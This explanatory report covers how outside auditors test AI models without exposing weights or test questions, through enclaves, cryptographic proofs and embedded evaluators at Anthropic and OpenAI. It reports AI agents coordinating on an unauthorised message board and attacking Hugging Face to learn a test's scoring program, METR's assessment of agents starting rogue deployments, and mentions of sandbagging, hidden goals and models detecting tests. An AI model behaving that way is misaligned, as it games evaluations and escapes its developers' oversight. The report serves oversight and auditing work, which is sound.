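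MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* points out that the evidence in step 3 comes from the chip, not from the company that operates it. But a fingerprint shows only that some fixed program is running. To identify the program, someone has to build it from published source code and get the same fingerprint, which requires the repeatable builds that Britain wanted from Huawei. Each side also sends a random number for the chip to include in its signed reply, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.

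The lowest layers of software come from the chip maker, usually Intel or AMD, and outsiders cannot rebuild them. Trask and colleagues argue that these layers are identical for every customer, so an operator cannot alter them to target one audit. The parties still have to trust that the cloud company and the chip maker won't collude against them.

Step 5 creates a small disclosure problem, because the code that runs a model can contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out parts of the code. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The auditor doesn't learn what the hidden parts calculate, but knows that they can't leak the auditor's questions. An auditor can hide its scoring methods the same way.

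### The first trials

OpenMined, which makes the software for this procedure, tried an early version in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They used an enclave on an NVIDIA H100, a graphics processor that runs large models. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's own, and the test data was five rows of a public biology dataset. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 71 seconds of that. The trial put no real secrets at risk, and both sides could see the model's design.

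In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on less suitable hardware. They put a compressed version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 into an Amazon enclave with no graphics processor. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic requests.

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
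|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

Using the enclave roughly doubled the cost of the audit, and doing without a graphics processor multiplied it by about 22, making the audit 48 times as expensive overall. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which excludes the cost of the enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expected that enclaves with graphics processors could reduce the overhead to about five times.

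### White-box tests inside an enclave

By 2026 the overhead was much lower, even for tests of a model's internals. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has designed an enclave set-up in which an auditor can record and alter a model's activations, compute gradients, and see which specialised parts of the model handle each input. Controls limit what leaves the enclave. Alejandro Tlaie, who works on the design, had already argued for examining models' internals in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025).

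The published timings come from McCann-Sayles and Verma's *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026). Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclaves, so it has an interest in showing that they work. On GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, the enclave caused a 33.4% slowdown in an audit that recorded activations, but only a 6.7% slowdown in ordinary use.

The difference comes from how graphics processors normally run a model. The system records the instructions for producing one token and replays the whole recording for each new token. An auditor's software for copying out activations doesn't work during a replay, so the main processor has to send hundreds of instructions one at a time. In an enclave, each instruction crosses an encrypted link, which adds a small delay.

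The percentages cover only the slowdown from the enclave itself. McCann-Sayles and Verma timed a second model at 0.445 seconds per run in normal use and 2.168 seconds when an auditor recorded activations inside an enclave, nearly five times as long. Recording them outside an enclave already took 1.567 seconds. A developer could probably tolerate this slowdown for an audit of a few weeks, and better software could keep the replay for every layer the auditor isn't examining.

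### A commercial model and a secret benchmark

In August 2026 Google announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single H100. The auditing institute AVERI tested it first, using prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. The prompts came from MLCommons, a benchmark organisation, and no model had ever processed them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran its own secret prompts.

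According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses, so they received the model's full answers as well as a score. Trask and colleagues do not report how Gemini performed.

They do report several gaps in the protection:

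- Google's code for running Gemini used proprietary functions, and replacing them would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only approved functions. It knew this and accepted the arrangement.
- Outsiders could not independently rebuild the enclave's operating system, because each build depends on private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

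Google also owned the cloud on which the test ran, so the enclave was supposed to hide the prompts from the company operating the machines. Google's weights were well protected from AVERI, but the prompts were safe from Google only if Google's code and services worked as promised. That is still a stronger safeguard than a promise not to keep logs, because Google would have had to build a leak into the system to cheat. A later trial could use another company's cloud, although a developer may not want to put its weights on a competitor's machines.

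Each of these trials also took a lot of preparation. *Cove*, a paper on audits among several parties that distrust each other, notes that existing projects build a custom protocol for each type of audit and must re-establish trust for each new set-up.

### Showing customers which model is answering

Enclaves can also let customers check that the model they use is the one that was audited. In Schnabl and colleagues' scheme, the audit's result goes into a public log together with fingerprints of the model and the test. When a customer later sends a prompt, another enclave runs the model only if the model's fingerprint matches the one in the log. The customer receives the answer with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

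A hash commitment alone cannot show which model is answering, but in this scheme the machine that produces the answer also signs it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such records in court after an accident. The insurer could also ask for the signed record of any answer that led to a claim. McCann-Sayles and Verma put the usual overhead of NVIDIA's enclaves at 5–7%. At that level, a developer could serve its business customers this way without raising prices much.

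The scheme also lets a developer submit a compressed version of its model to the audit and sell the full one. An attestation would prove that the compressed version was made from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. In the trial, the compressed and full versions of Llama scored 7.5 percentage points apart on general knowledge, partly because they ran with different settings.

### What an enclave changes in Arrow's problem

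Stephenson and colleagues add an enclave to their model of the inventor and the investor. An inventor whose idea is worth 100, and who could make 40 from it alone, shows the investor nothing if there is no enclave. When there is one, each side sends a software agent into it. The inventor's agent reveals the whole idea, and the investor's agent makes an offer. If both accept, the idea and the money change hands together. If either refuses, the enclave deletes everything, so the investor cannot take the idea without paying.

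To predict the price, Stephenson and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in economics. It picks the split that maximises the product of what each side gains compared with walking away. If the inventor receives *u*, the investor receives 100 − *u*, and the rule maximises

(*u* − 40)(100 − *u*)

The slope of this expression is 140 − 2*u*, which is zero at *u* = 70. So the inventor gets 70 and the investor gets 30, each 30 more than without a deal. In general, the inventor's share is (1 + α₀)/2.

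Software agents can misjudge a price. Stephenson and colleagues show that capping the investor's budget limits overpayment, while the inventor's agent rejects offers that are too low. But in their model, the inventor's agent rejects any offer below 70, so an investor's agent that errs equally often above and below that price would lose half its deals, however small its errors. An inventor who would make only 40 alone should accept 69, so a practical system needs to tolerate offers slightly below 70.

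An audit is simpler in that the auditor never has to receive the weights, so the enclave can delete them whatever the result.

### How valuable a secret can an enclave hold?

All this assumes that nobody breaks into the enclave. Stephenson and colleagues consider splitting a secret among several operators, so that *k* of them would have to collude to read it. Suppose each operator's breach is detected with independent probability *p*. All of them escape detection with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, and each then gains an equal share of the secret's value, ω/*k*. If anyone is caught, each of them pays a penalty *C*. Collusion does not pay if the expected gain is no larger than the expected penalty:

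(1 − *p*)^*k* × ω/*k* ≤ [1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] × *C*

Solving for ω gives the largest value that is safe to put inside, Φ:

ω ≤ Φ = *kC*[1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*] / (1 − *p*)^*k*

(Stephenson and colleagues give the same limit, although an intermediate step in their paper mixes up the probabilities.) With three operators and a 50% chance of detecting each breach, all three escape one time in eight. Φ is then 3*C* × (7/8)/(1/8), or 21*C*. The limit falls quickly when breaches are harder to detect:

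| Chance of detecting each breach | One operator | Two must collude | Three must collude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1*C* | 6*C* | 21*C* |
| 10% | 0.11*C* | 0.47*C* | 1.1*C* |
| 0.5% | 0.005*C* | 0.02*C* | 0.045*C* |

Stephenson and colleagues use the lowest of these detection rates in their rough estimate. They set *C* at $7.5 billion, which is what they think a large cloud company would lose if customers abandoned its enclaves. They also assume that larger conspiracies are disproportionately easy to notice, and get a limit of about $1 billion. With the same figures but independent detection, as in the formula above, the limit is about $340 million.

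Either limit would cover the cost of training an advanced model, which Bucknall and colleagues put at tens of millions of dollars in early 2025. But a rival that stole the weights would also save the cost of the research and failed experiments behind them, and could start selling the product at once. Suppose the weights of a leading model would bring the thieves $10 billion. At 21*C*, a penalty of about $480 million for each operator would deter them. At a detection rate of 0.5%, the penalty would have to be about $220 billion each, far more than a court is likely to award.

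The figures for three operators are also too generous for an audit. Splitting a secret works well in storage, but to run the model, somebody normally has to put the pieces together. The operators could instead compute jointly on their separate pieces, but that would be very slow with a large model. A single operator therefore holds everything during a test, and the limit drops from 21*C* to *C* even at a 50% detection rate. Schnabl and colleagues point out that repeating the audit on several brands of enclave gives people more reason to trust the result, but also increases the risk, because a break in any one of the enclaves exposes the weights.

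The formula also applies only to thieves who can be punished. For a foreign intelligence service, *C* may be close to zero, which would make Φ close to zero too.

An inventor whose idea is worth more than the limit Φ can still reveal part of it. If Φ is 50 and the idea is worth 100, she sells half of it for 35 and makes 20 from the rest, for a total of 55 instead of 70. A developer can't do this in an audit, because a model won't run with only half its weights.

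### Inspectors that forget

In Stephenson and colleagues' model, the investor's agent reads the whole idea but cannot take it away. *Conditional Recall* studies this ability to forget through an imagined pill that erases chosen memories and leaves a reminder that the person took it. In one example, an American agent wants to sell the Soviet Union a list of spies. The KGB won't pay until it has checked the list, and has no reason to pay afterwards. If the KGB's officer could commit to forgetting the names unless he bought them, he would gain nothing by reading the list and then refusing to pay.

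Software can delete what it has read, but it could also keep a hidden copy, so a seller has no reason to believe a promise to delete on its own. An enclave makes the promise believable because its attestation shows both sides in advance what the program will do with its memory.

The inspector in an audit could be a language model. The forum post *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* proposes running an open-source language model inside an enclave. It could repeatedly check a developer's internal practices, or monitor use of a model within limits that outsiders can verify. In the insurer's case, the inspector might read every training log and internal message about the model and report only whether any employee had seen signs of a hidden goal. It could base each question on the last answer, and because it reads everything, it could find problems the auditor hadn't thought to ask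 about.

Such an inspector has three weaknesses. First, it may miss problems. In tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, an AI agent with its best tools identified a planted behaviour in only 58% of runs. Second, a dishonest developer could download an open-source inspector before the audit and rewrite documents until it finds nothing wrong. The auditor could make this harder by keeping its instructions to the inspector secret. Third, the enclave deletes the inspector's reasoning along with everything else, so nobody can check a surprising verdict. Keeping an encrypted transcript, with the key split between several parties, would allow an appeal, but the secret would then still exist outside the developer's control.

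The inspector's report can also reveal too much. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) tests models that handle private inputs inside an enclave. A separate model, deliberately chosen from a different vendor, supervises them as a monitor and paraphraser.

### Do language models behave differently in an enclave?

A software agent that negotiates for an inventor has to be willing to reveal the idea once it is safe to do so. Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested this with ten language models in *Security awareness in LLM agents*. Each model played a seller's agent answering a buyer who asked about an invention. They varied what they told the model about its surroundings. With ten inventions and five runs of each case, there were 2,000 runs in total. Another language model scored each reply from 0 (revealed nothing) to 1 (revealed everything).

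| What the model learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in an enclave | 0.303 |
| It was in an enclave | 0.445 |
| It was in an enclave, and an attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| It was in an enclave, but the attestation check failed | 0.091 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed check than after a mere claim of an enclave. A successful check raised disclosure in seven models, with the largest rise in Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.237 to 0.640. It lowered disclosure in the other three, and GPT-4o's score fell by 0.531. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can recognise signs of danger but cannot reliably recognise safety.

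The experiment doesn't fully support the second half of that conclusion. None of the models was in an enclave, and the "check" was a tool that returned true or false. A careful agent has good reason to doubt a bare "true", so responding only slightly to it might be sound judgement. The increase from 0.303 to 0.445 is more worrying because it came from a sentence in the prompt that anyone could have written, including a dishonest buyer trying to get an agent to reveal information.

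The research began with an earlier experiment in which Bottazzi and Park had language models play Diplomacy, a board game about alliances. The models could talk privately, and the contents of these talks would disappear unless the players reached a pact. Bottazzi and Park expected more alliances, but the models formed fewer and weaker ones.

Running an audit in an enclave would not in itself alert a model with a hidden goal that it was being tested. Bottazzi and Park point out that a language model runs in exactly the same way in an enclave as on an ordinary server, and that its only information about its surroundings is the text it receives. The auditor's questions might still reveal the test.

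### Proving a result with mathematics

Anyone who uses an enclave has to trust the company that made the chip. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't require that trust. It shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In an audit, the statement might be that the model with a given published fingerprint answered 94% of a list of questions correctly.

The proof works roughly as follows:

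1. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them.
2. It runs the test and writes down every addition and multiplication as an equation.
3. It combines the equations into polynomials, arranged so that two of them are identical only if every equation is correct.
4. A checker picks a point at random, and the developer shows that the two polynomials have the same value there. Extra random numbers mixed into the polynomials keep the weights hidden.

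One point is enough because two different polynomials are equal at few points. For example, *x*² and 3*x* − 2 are equal only when *x* is 1 or 2. Two different polynomials of degree *d* are equal at no more than *d* points. If *d* is a billion and the checker chooses among 2²⁵⁴ points, a false statement passes less than once in 10⁶⁷ attempts.

The drawback is that proofs are slow to produce. South and co-authors built such a system for machine learning in 2024, and Schnabl and colleagues describe it as orders of magnitude slower than their own enclave. If proving took 1,000 times as long as running the model, a one-hour test would take about six weeks.

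A proof also doesn't keep the auditor's questions secret, because the developer must see them to run the test. But the auditor can withhold them until the developer has committed to its weights, so that the developer cannot change the model in response.

Other cryptographic methods could hide more, at least in theory. The table draws on Stephenson and colleagues' comparison.

| Method | How it could help an audit | Main difficulty |
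|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proves a result about hidden weights | Slow, and the developer sees the questions |
| Homomorphic encryption | Lets the developer run its model on questions that stay encrypted | Very costly computation |
| Multi-party computation | Splits the secret among several parties who calculate together | Enough of them could collude |
| Indistinguishability obfuscation | Scrambles a program so that people can run it without learning how it works | Still largely theoretical |

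A correct proof can still mislead, because it doesn't show which other results the developer left out. Trask and colleagues cite a case in which a leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and published only the best result. A proof would have confirmed that the published score was accurate. An attestation has the same weakness, so developers should have to register each test before running it and publish every result.

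Recomputation takes less computing. A trusted machine reruns a random sample of the work and compares the results. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed this method and others. If a developer had faked 5% of a model's answers, rerunning 90 randomly chosen answers would catch at least one fake 99% of the time. But the trusted machine needs the weights, so the developer would probably want it to be an enclave.

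### When someone breaks the hardware

Researchers have repeatedly found ways into enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues mention side channels, in which an attacker infers secrets from clues such as timing, and active attacks that interfere with a running enclave. They also cite memory aliasing, reported in 2025, which makes two addresses point to the same memory location, so an attacker can reach data through an address the processor doesn't protect. Attacks that require physical access are a particular concern in an audit, because whoever hosts the enclave has unlimited access to the machine.

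An attacker may not need access to the machine that runs the audit. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the system of trust fails if a chip's secret numbers leak. Someone who extracted them from one genuine chip could make an ordinary computer produce a valid attestation. The developer would find the signature valid and send its weights to a machine that the attacker could read.

An attestation includes the version of the chip's built-in software, so the parties can reject versions with known faults. Stephenson and colleagues suggest adding a "proof of cloud" to guard against physical access to the machine. The parties could also choose a host with no interest in either secret, such as an escrow company with guards and cameras. None of these precautions protects against a flaw that only the attacker knows about. The test questions are at less risk than the weights, because few people would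 spend months taking a chip apart to get them.

### Leaky results and unplanned questions

Even a perfect enclave releases its results. A score on 500 questions has 501 possible values, so it carries about 9 bits of information. At 16 bits per number, the activations from one layer of a model with a width of 4,096 take up 65,536 bits per token. Activations can reveal the weights, so a white-box audit needs a strict limit on what data can leave the enclave.

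Information can leak in other ways as models grow. Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need many enclaves working together. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warn that the timing of messages between these enclaves could reveal details of the model, even if the messages are encrypted.

Auditors find it hard to explore when both sides must approve all code. If each approval took 28 minutes, as in OpenMined's first trial, a 200-step investigation would need about 93 hours of meetings. The UK team that looked for sandbagging models had 240 person-hours for the whole job.

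The two sides can avoid most of these meetings by approving a set of tools in advance, as Pour Demain's design does for activations. The auditor then chooses inputs privately and uses the tools in any order. Retraining could be one of these tools, with the retrained weights staying inside the enclave. That would give an auditor the technique that worked best for the UK team, but no one has reported trying it in the trials so far.

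Some evidence never reaches the enclave. An engineer may have noticed something odd during training but not written it down, and an auditor will only hear about it by talking to the engineer.

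## What happens when auditors work inside the company?

In embedded evaluation, outside auditors work in the developer's offices with access close to an employee's. They can ask the engineers what they noticed during training, which no enclave or interface makes possible. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they can also watch models develop during training, follow decisions about building and using them, and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

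Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. Some of the worst dangers may arise while the company uses a model internally, for instance if the model tampers with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, for example on whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model. Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested.

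Apollo looks for signs of models working against their developers. It was preparing to become an embedded auditor when it published this, so it had a stake in the conclusion. But its second point is hard to dispute, because no test of a model can show how the company responds to a warning.

### Reading the full version of a risk report

Before auditors worked inside AI companies, they read documents that the public could not see. In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR read existing internal documents, received written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. It tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence.

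In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy. Anthropic revised the report during the review, so METR assessed both the 11 February version and the one it received on 3 March. It expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later version, and promised a new review if any change materially affected its opinion. Without such a promise, a company could publish a different report from the one the auditor had endorsed.

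For another review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its February risk report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

In all these reviews, much of the evidence came through the company, and an employee can answer a question truthfully without mentioning a related problem.

### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR wanted to know whether AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) could start a "rogue deployment" inside these companies, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The audit had five steps:

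1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written-out reasoning.
2. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could publish.
5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date, as a notice and not for approval.

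METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' defences. It expected this to become easier for agents in the following months.

The companies could not veto the public report, whereas some of METR's earlier agreements had required it to submit reports for approval. The companies could still remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. Anonymising protects a secret much as a clean team does by reporting totals before a merger. But an insurer covering businesses that use one company's model needs to know which company a worrying fact is about, and METR chose not to invite comparisons between the companies.

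METR also let each company withdraw without public notice at any point before that company approved the release of its information. Four companies stayed and were named, but readers cannot know whether any others joined and left. If every company with an alarming private report withdrew from such an exercise, the public would see only reassuring results, however common alarming ones were. A better rule would be to name all participants at the start and report any departures.

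METR says that its need for good relations with the companies influenced its decisions. It objected to cuts only when it thought they mattered a good deal, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but an auditor who depends on a company's goodwill might unintentionally hold unflattering claims to a higher standard than flattering ones.

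### Six days at OpenAI

METR's next major audit investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR worked on site at OpenAI for six days, without payment, and published its findings on 26 August 2026.

About 1,200 agents that were meant to stay isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and 700 of them took part in the attack. METR concluded that they were trying to find out how the scoring program for a test called ExploitGym worked. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development.

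Being on site did not guarantee good evidence. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, that is, fake. If an auditor based a conclusion on ten transcripts chosen at random, the chance that at least one was fake would be

1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%

An auditor therefore has to compare what agents appear to have done with records the agents could not alter, such as network logs kept on a separate system.

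Six days may be enough to reconstruct an attack that is known to have happened. The insurer's question about a hidden goal is harder to investigate because there may be no incident to start from.

### Embedded evaluation at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. It includes attacking the models to find weaknesses and testing their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had set standards for what embedded auditors should see or how they should report it.

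Four weeks later, Anthropic said that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access", and that METR would publish its risk assessments. It was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent, which it takes to mean that they hold no shares in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it.

Accenture doesn't fit that description well. Anthropic had earlier announced it as a strategic partner that would train about 30,000 of its own staff on Claude, Anthropic's model, and help clients adopt it. A harsh evaluation of Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's own sales. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also pays Accenture for the evaluation, and that Anthropic said when announcing the deal that pooled or government funding would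 be better. With pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, and someone other than the developers could choose the auditors.

METR has more financial independence. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, but it still needs developers to give it access.

A consulting firm as large as Accenture could pay the developer substantial damages after a leak, but it has a commercial reason to be lenient. A nonprofit that sells nothing to the developer has less reason to be lenient, but it could compensate the developer for only a small part of a serious loss. The insurer should therefore care more about where the auditor's income comes from, while the developer should care more about whether the auditor could cover damages.

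### Embedded evaluation at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms for two of them. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further details of all four.

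| Auditor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether they try to, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it | Six people work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |
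| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training that rewards a model for good results) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | The pilot lasts six weeks from early December |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives the fullest account of working inside a company. Its staff get access to a few OpenAI models, including at least one that the company uses only internally, and can read the models' written reasoning. They can also review selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI approves the staff and provides their devices, computing power and workspace, but pays no fee.

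OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access Transluce requests, and Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers can then draw the adverse inference that Brundage and colleagues recommend when a company refuses access. Transluce says the pilot does not give it employee-like access, and it plans a broader assessment in early 2027.

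Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If one of these models misbehaved, Transluce could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted findings, but not the public. The insurer would lose little, since its clients use released models, but everyone else would miss evidence about internal use, the stage that worries Apollo most.

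Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot and calls the four organisations good choices, but argues it falls short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work for OpenAI. That seems fair, because an audit is meant to inform people outside the company, and Goodfire's findings are mainly for people inside it.

### Who may talk to the auditors?

OpenAI has limited whom the auditors may talk to. NPR reports that Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four auditors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system.

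An employee with bad news has a reason to keep quiet if OpenAI will hear about the conversation first, and OpenAI's record may make people more cautious. Koch (2026), who works with AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's latest firings show the risks of self-policing.

OpenAI told NPR that auditors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. It would be better for the auditor to choose people at random. Suppose 200 employees worked on a model and 5 of them know about a serious problem. If the auditor interviewed 30 at random, it would have about a 56% chance of reaching at least one of the five. If the company chose the 30, it could leave out all five. Random selection also protects the employees, because nobody has to volunteer. But the interviews would have to be private, since employees would be less likely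 to speak openly in front of a manager.

Auditors are also limited in how they can use these conversations. Apollo may not publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is reasonable because employees can be wrong or repeat rumours. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The refusal is then also evidence, but it is weak evidence if Apollo cannot say what OpenAI refused to confirm.

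### The dispute over publication

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were privately seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

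The companies feared that embedded auditors would take secrets to rivals. Another person, who knew about earlier dealings with the developers, told Reuters that some of the information companies want to protect can also be needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and cuts.

METR's rules illustrate this overlap. In a post about its security, METR (2026) sorts its data into four categories, the most sensitive of which contains details of models' architecture and training, release dates and internal incidents. A record of an incident may be the best available evidence that a model is dangerous, and a company could reasonably want to keep it confidential. In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, such a record belongs to both *P*, what the developer wants to hide, and *R*, what the auditor requires.

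The companies' positions changed during the talks. Stan (2026) summarises the Reuters report in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic seemed to have dropped that demand in its talks with some evaluators. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. It keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work.

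A new firm may well misread its evidence, and a developer can help by pointing out errors. That doesn't require a right of approval, which also lets the developer block a correct report. If the new firms include Accenture, Anthropic can block reports from an auditor that it also pays.

According to Stan, OpenAI told Reuters that it was not asking for the power to approve a report as a whole. It usually cuts confidential details, and evaluators may disclose that the cuts were large. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also asks for time to fix problems before publication, in the principles for outside assessors it published in September.

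Delaying publication makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but the delay needs a fixed end date, or it works like a veto. A delay can also make a report out of date. If OpenAI retrained a model in the meantime to fix a problem, the auditor's other findings might no longer apply, so the auditor would have to test the new version before publishing.

### Would minders and work bans keep secrets in?

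One of two ideas Reuters reports for preventing leaks is to have the developer's employees watch the auditors at work. A minder could stop an auditor from photographing a screen, but not from remembering what was on it. The minder would also see the auditor's tests, and employees would speak less frankly to auditors with a colleague listening. The court order in the authors' lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft has a better rule, which lets the owner of source code watch from outside the room, and only to prevent copying.

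The other idea is to bar auditors working at one company from working at another at the same time. If the ban covered whole organisations, METR would have had to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI in November. Each developer would have had fewer qualified auditors to draw on, and METR could not have used what it learned about good safeguards at one company to judge the other. If the ban covered only individuals, an organisation could send a separate team to each company.

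Even then, an auditor could finish at one company on Friday and start at a rival on Monday. OpenAI's terms therefore include cooling-off periods, which courts would not reliably impose on their own. If a training secret lost half its value every three months, it would be worth a quarter of its original value after a six-month break and about 6% after a year. But an auditor who took six months off after every four-month assignment would spend only 40% of the time auditing. The developer could reduce this lost time by requiring long breaks only for auditors who had seen its training methods, and shorter ones for those who had only tested models.

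### METR's six levels of confidentiality

METR, which works with several competing developers, also has its own confidentiality rules. It assigns all information one of six levels, from public to internally siloed, according to its February 2026 description of the rules. Documents and Slack channels carry the level as a prefix, so staff don't have to rely on memory.

METR applies its strictest rules to information about unreleased models. It gives each model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and staff use it even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean. Only the researchers involved can use the model or see its answers. They also work with a private copy of METR's analysis software, so other staff can't see what they are doing.

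New employees practise answering awkward questions in one-to-one mock interviews. METR also gives them a list of easy mistakes:

- putting sensitive information in the name of a calendar event, which then appears on the screen outside a meeting room
- telling people that METR does not have access to a model, because a refusal to answer about another model would then be revealing
- betting on public prediction markets about subjects on which METR may have inside knowledge

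These rules mainly prevent accidental leaks. They also limit how much any one dishonest employee could give away, but researchers still know the secrets of their own projects and could use good ideas from them elsewhere, despite the codenames.

Confidentiality can also keep useful information from the public. METR's staff may comment on developers only when public information supports what they say. Outside official statements, they should also avoid broad remarks, such as saying that no company can yet do a certain task. A staff member who knew that a common public belief about AI was wrong might therefore be unable to correct it.

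### The two security incidents

In March 2026 a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud computer that had a key for using public models. A fault silently switched off the login on the researcher's app, leaving it open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and got the key by asking one of the agents. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing credits, which a developer had given METR for free.

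METR failed to notice because it was used to heavy traffic and frequent error messages, its dashboard did not show blocked requests to everyone, and its free credits had no spending limit. The damage could have been worse, but only a few people had sensitive access, so the researcher could not reach confidential models or information.

In May, attackers used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. They seemed to want money, and possibly access to frontier models. Around the same time, METR's public website for viewing transcripts had a bug that could have exposed unpublished data. The site's database wasn't supposed to hold sensitive data, but some sensitive model data had ended up there by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward.

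The attackers had tried that part of the website in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug. METR had taken the faulty feature offline when it first responded to the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. It has since hired a security lead, moved its public websites onto separate systems, and added alerts for unusual spending.

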